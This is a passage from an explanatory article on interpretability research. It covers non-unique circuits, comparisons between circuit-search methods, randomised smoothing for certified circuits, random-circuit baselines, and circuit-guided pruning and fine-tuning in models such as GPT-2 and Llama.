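Circuits can also differ between networks that learned the same task. Dhawan ran the search over cell types on 50 versions of flyvis with the same wiring plan, and the search succeeded in 25. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 successful sets, but much of the rest of each set varied. A circuit found in a single trained network may therefore describe only that network.

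### Several correct circuits

Even perfect data and unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) worked with toy networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, several structurally different circuits, and several interpretations of what they compute, could satisfy the usual criteria. Passing the tests therefore does not prove that a circuit is the explanation, because another might pass equally well.

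Seth and colleagues report what may be a larger example. They applied six search methods to name completion in GPT-2 Small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had found by hand. Three gradient methods recovered 60–67% of those heads. Contextual decomposition recovered none, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Its circuit still scored 0.89 with matched prompts and 1.00 with zeros. But it may not be a second circuit, because if it contained 70% of the model's components, as the settings imply, it probably included many of the same heads below the top 15.

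Randomised smoothing partly solves the problem of unstable searches. The researcher runs the search many times, giving each example a small chance of being included in each run, and keeps the neurons that appear in most runs. If the chance is 10% and someone replaces three examples, the probability that a run includes at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. A neuron's share of the runs can therefore change by at most about 27 percentage points. A neuron that appeared in 80% of runs would still appear in at least about 53%, so the researcher would still keep it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomised smoothing to give this kind of guarantee.

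Such a guarantee covers small changes to the examples, up to a limit that the researcher can calculate. It does not resolve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, because a stable circuit may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. In the example with two groups of neurons, a search that always selects A over B would return A in every run, and A would be certified as stable even though B explains the behaviour just as well.

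### Random circuits of equal size

Each of the scores so far is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a random circuit. In the animacy study, the circuits' faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than that of random sets of edges of the same size, so the random sets recovered almost nothing.

Outperforming a random set of edges is easy for a sparse circuit. If the random set contains 10% of a model's edges, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including every edge of a given three-edge path, so it is unlikely to carry much information from the input to the output. Random sets of connected paths would be a fairer comparison. Neurons as active as those in the circuit and an untrained copy of the network are also useful controls.

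Random circuits are harder to outperform when the circuits are large. In Seth and colleagues' experiment with six models, the name-completion circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored only 1.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 7.2 times as high.

A circuit can clearly outperform random circuits and still not work. Dhawan tested the cell types that biologists associate with motion detection in the fly, keeping only those types active in each of 50 networks. Each set of cell types was scored by how many of 8 kinds of cell kept their direction preferences. In 35 networks, the biologists' set scored higher than all 20 random sets. A set no better than random would do this at most about once in 21 attempts, so the biologists' choice is clearly informative. But the random sets were easy to beat, since 989 of the 1,000 scored 0 and the other 11 scored 1.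 The biologists' set reached the required score of 6 in only four networks.

Random controls are also useful when researchers use a circuit to fine-tune or prune a model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned models by updating only the 30% of weights that a circuit ranked highest, or a random 30%. Across 16 combinations of model and ranking method, the average difference in accuracy was −0.001, so the circuits gave no advantage. The choice of ranking mattered a lot for pruning, which they tested by removing 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and asking it yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model kept 52% of its original accuracy with random removal, 57% with integrated gradients and 99% with the best circuit-based ranking. Across ten rankings, those whose circuits were more faithful with matched prompts tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This correlation comes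 from one model, one task and one random seed, but it is a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone when choosing what to delete from a model.
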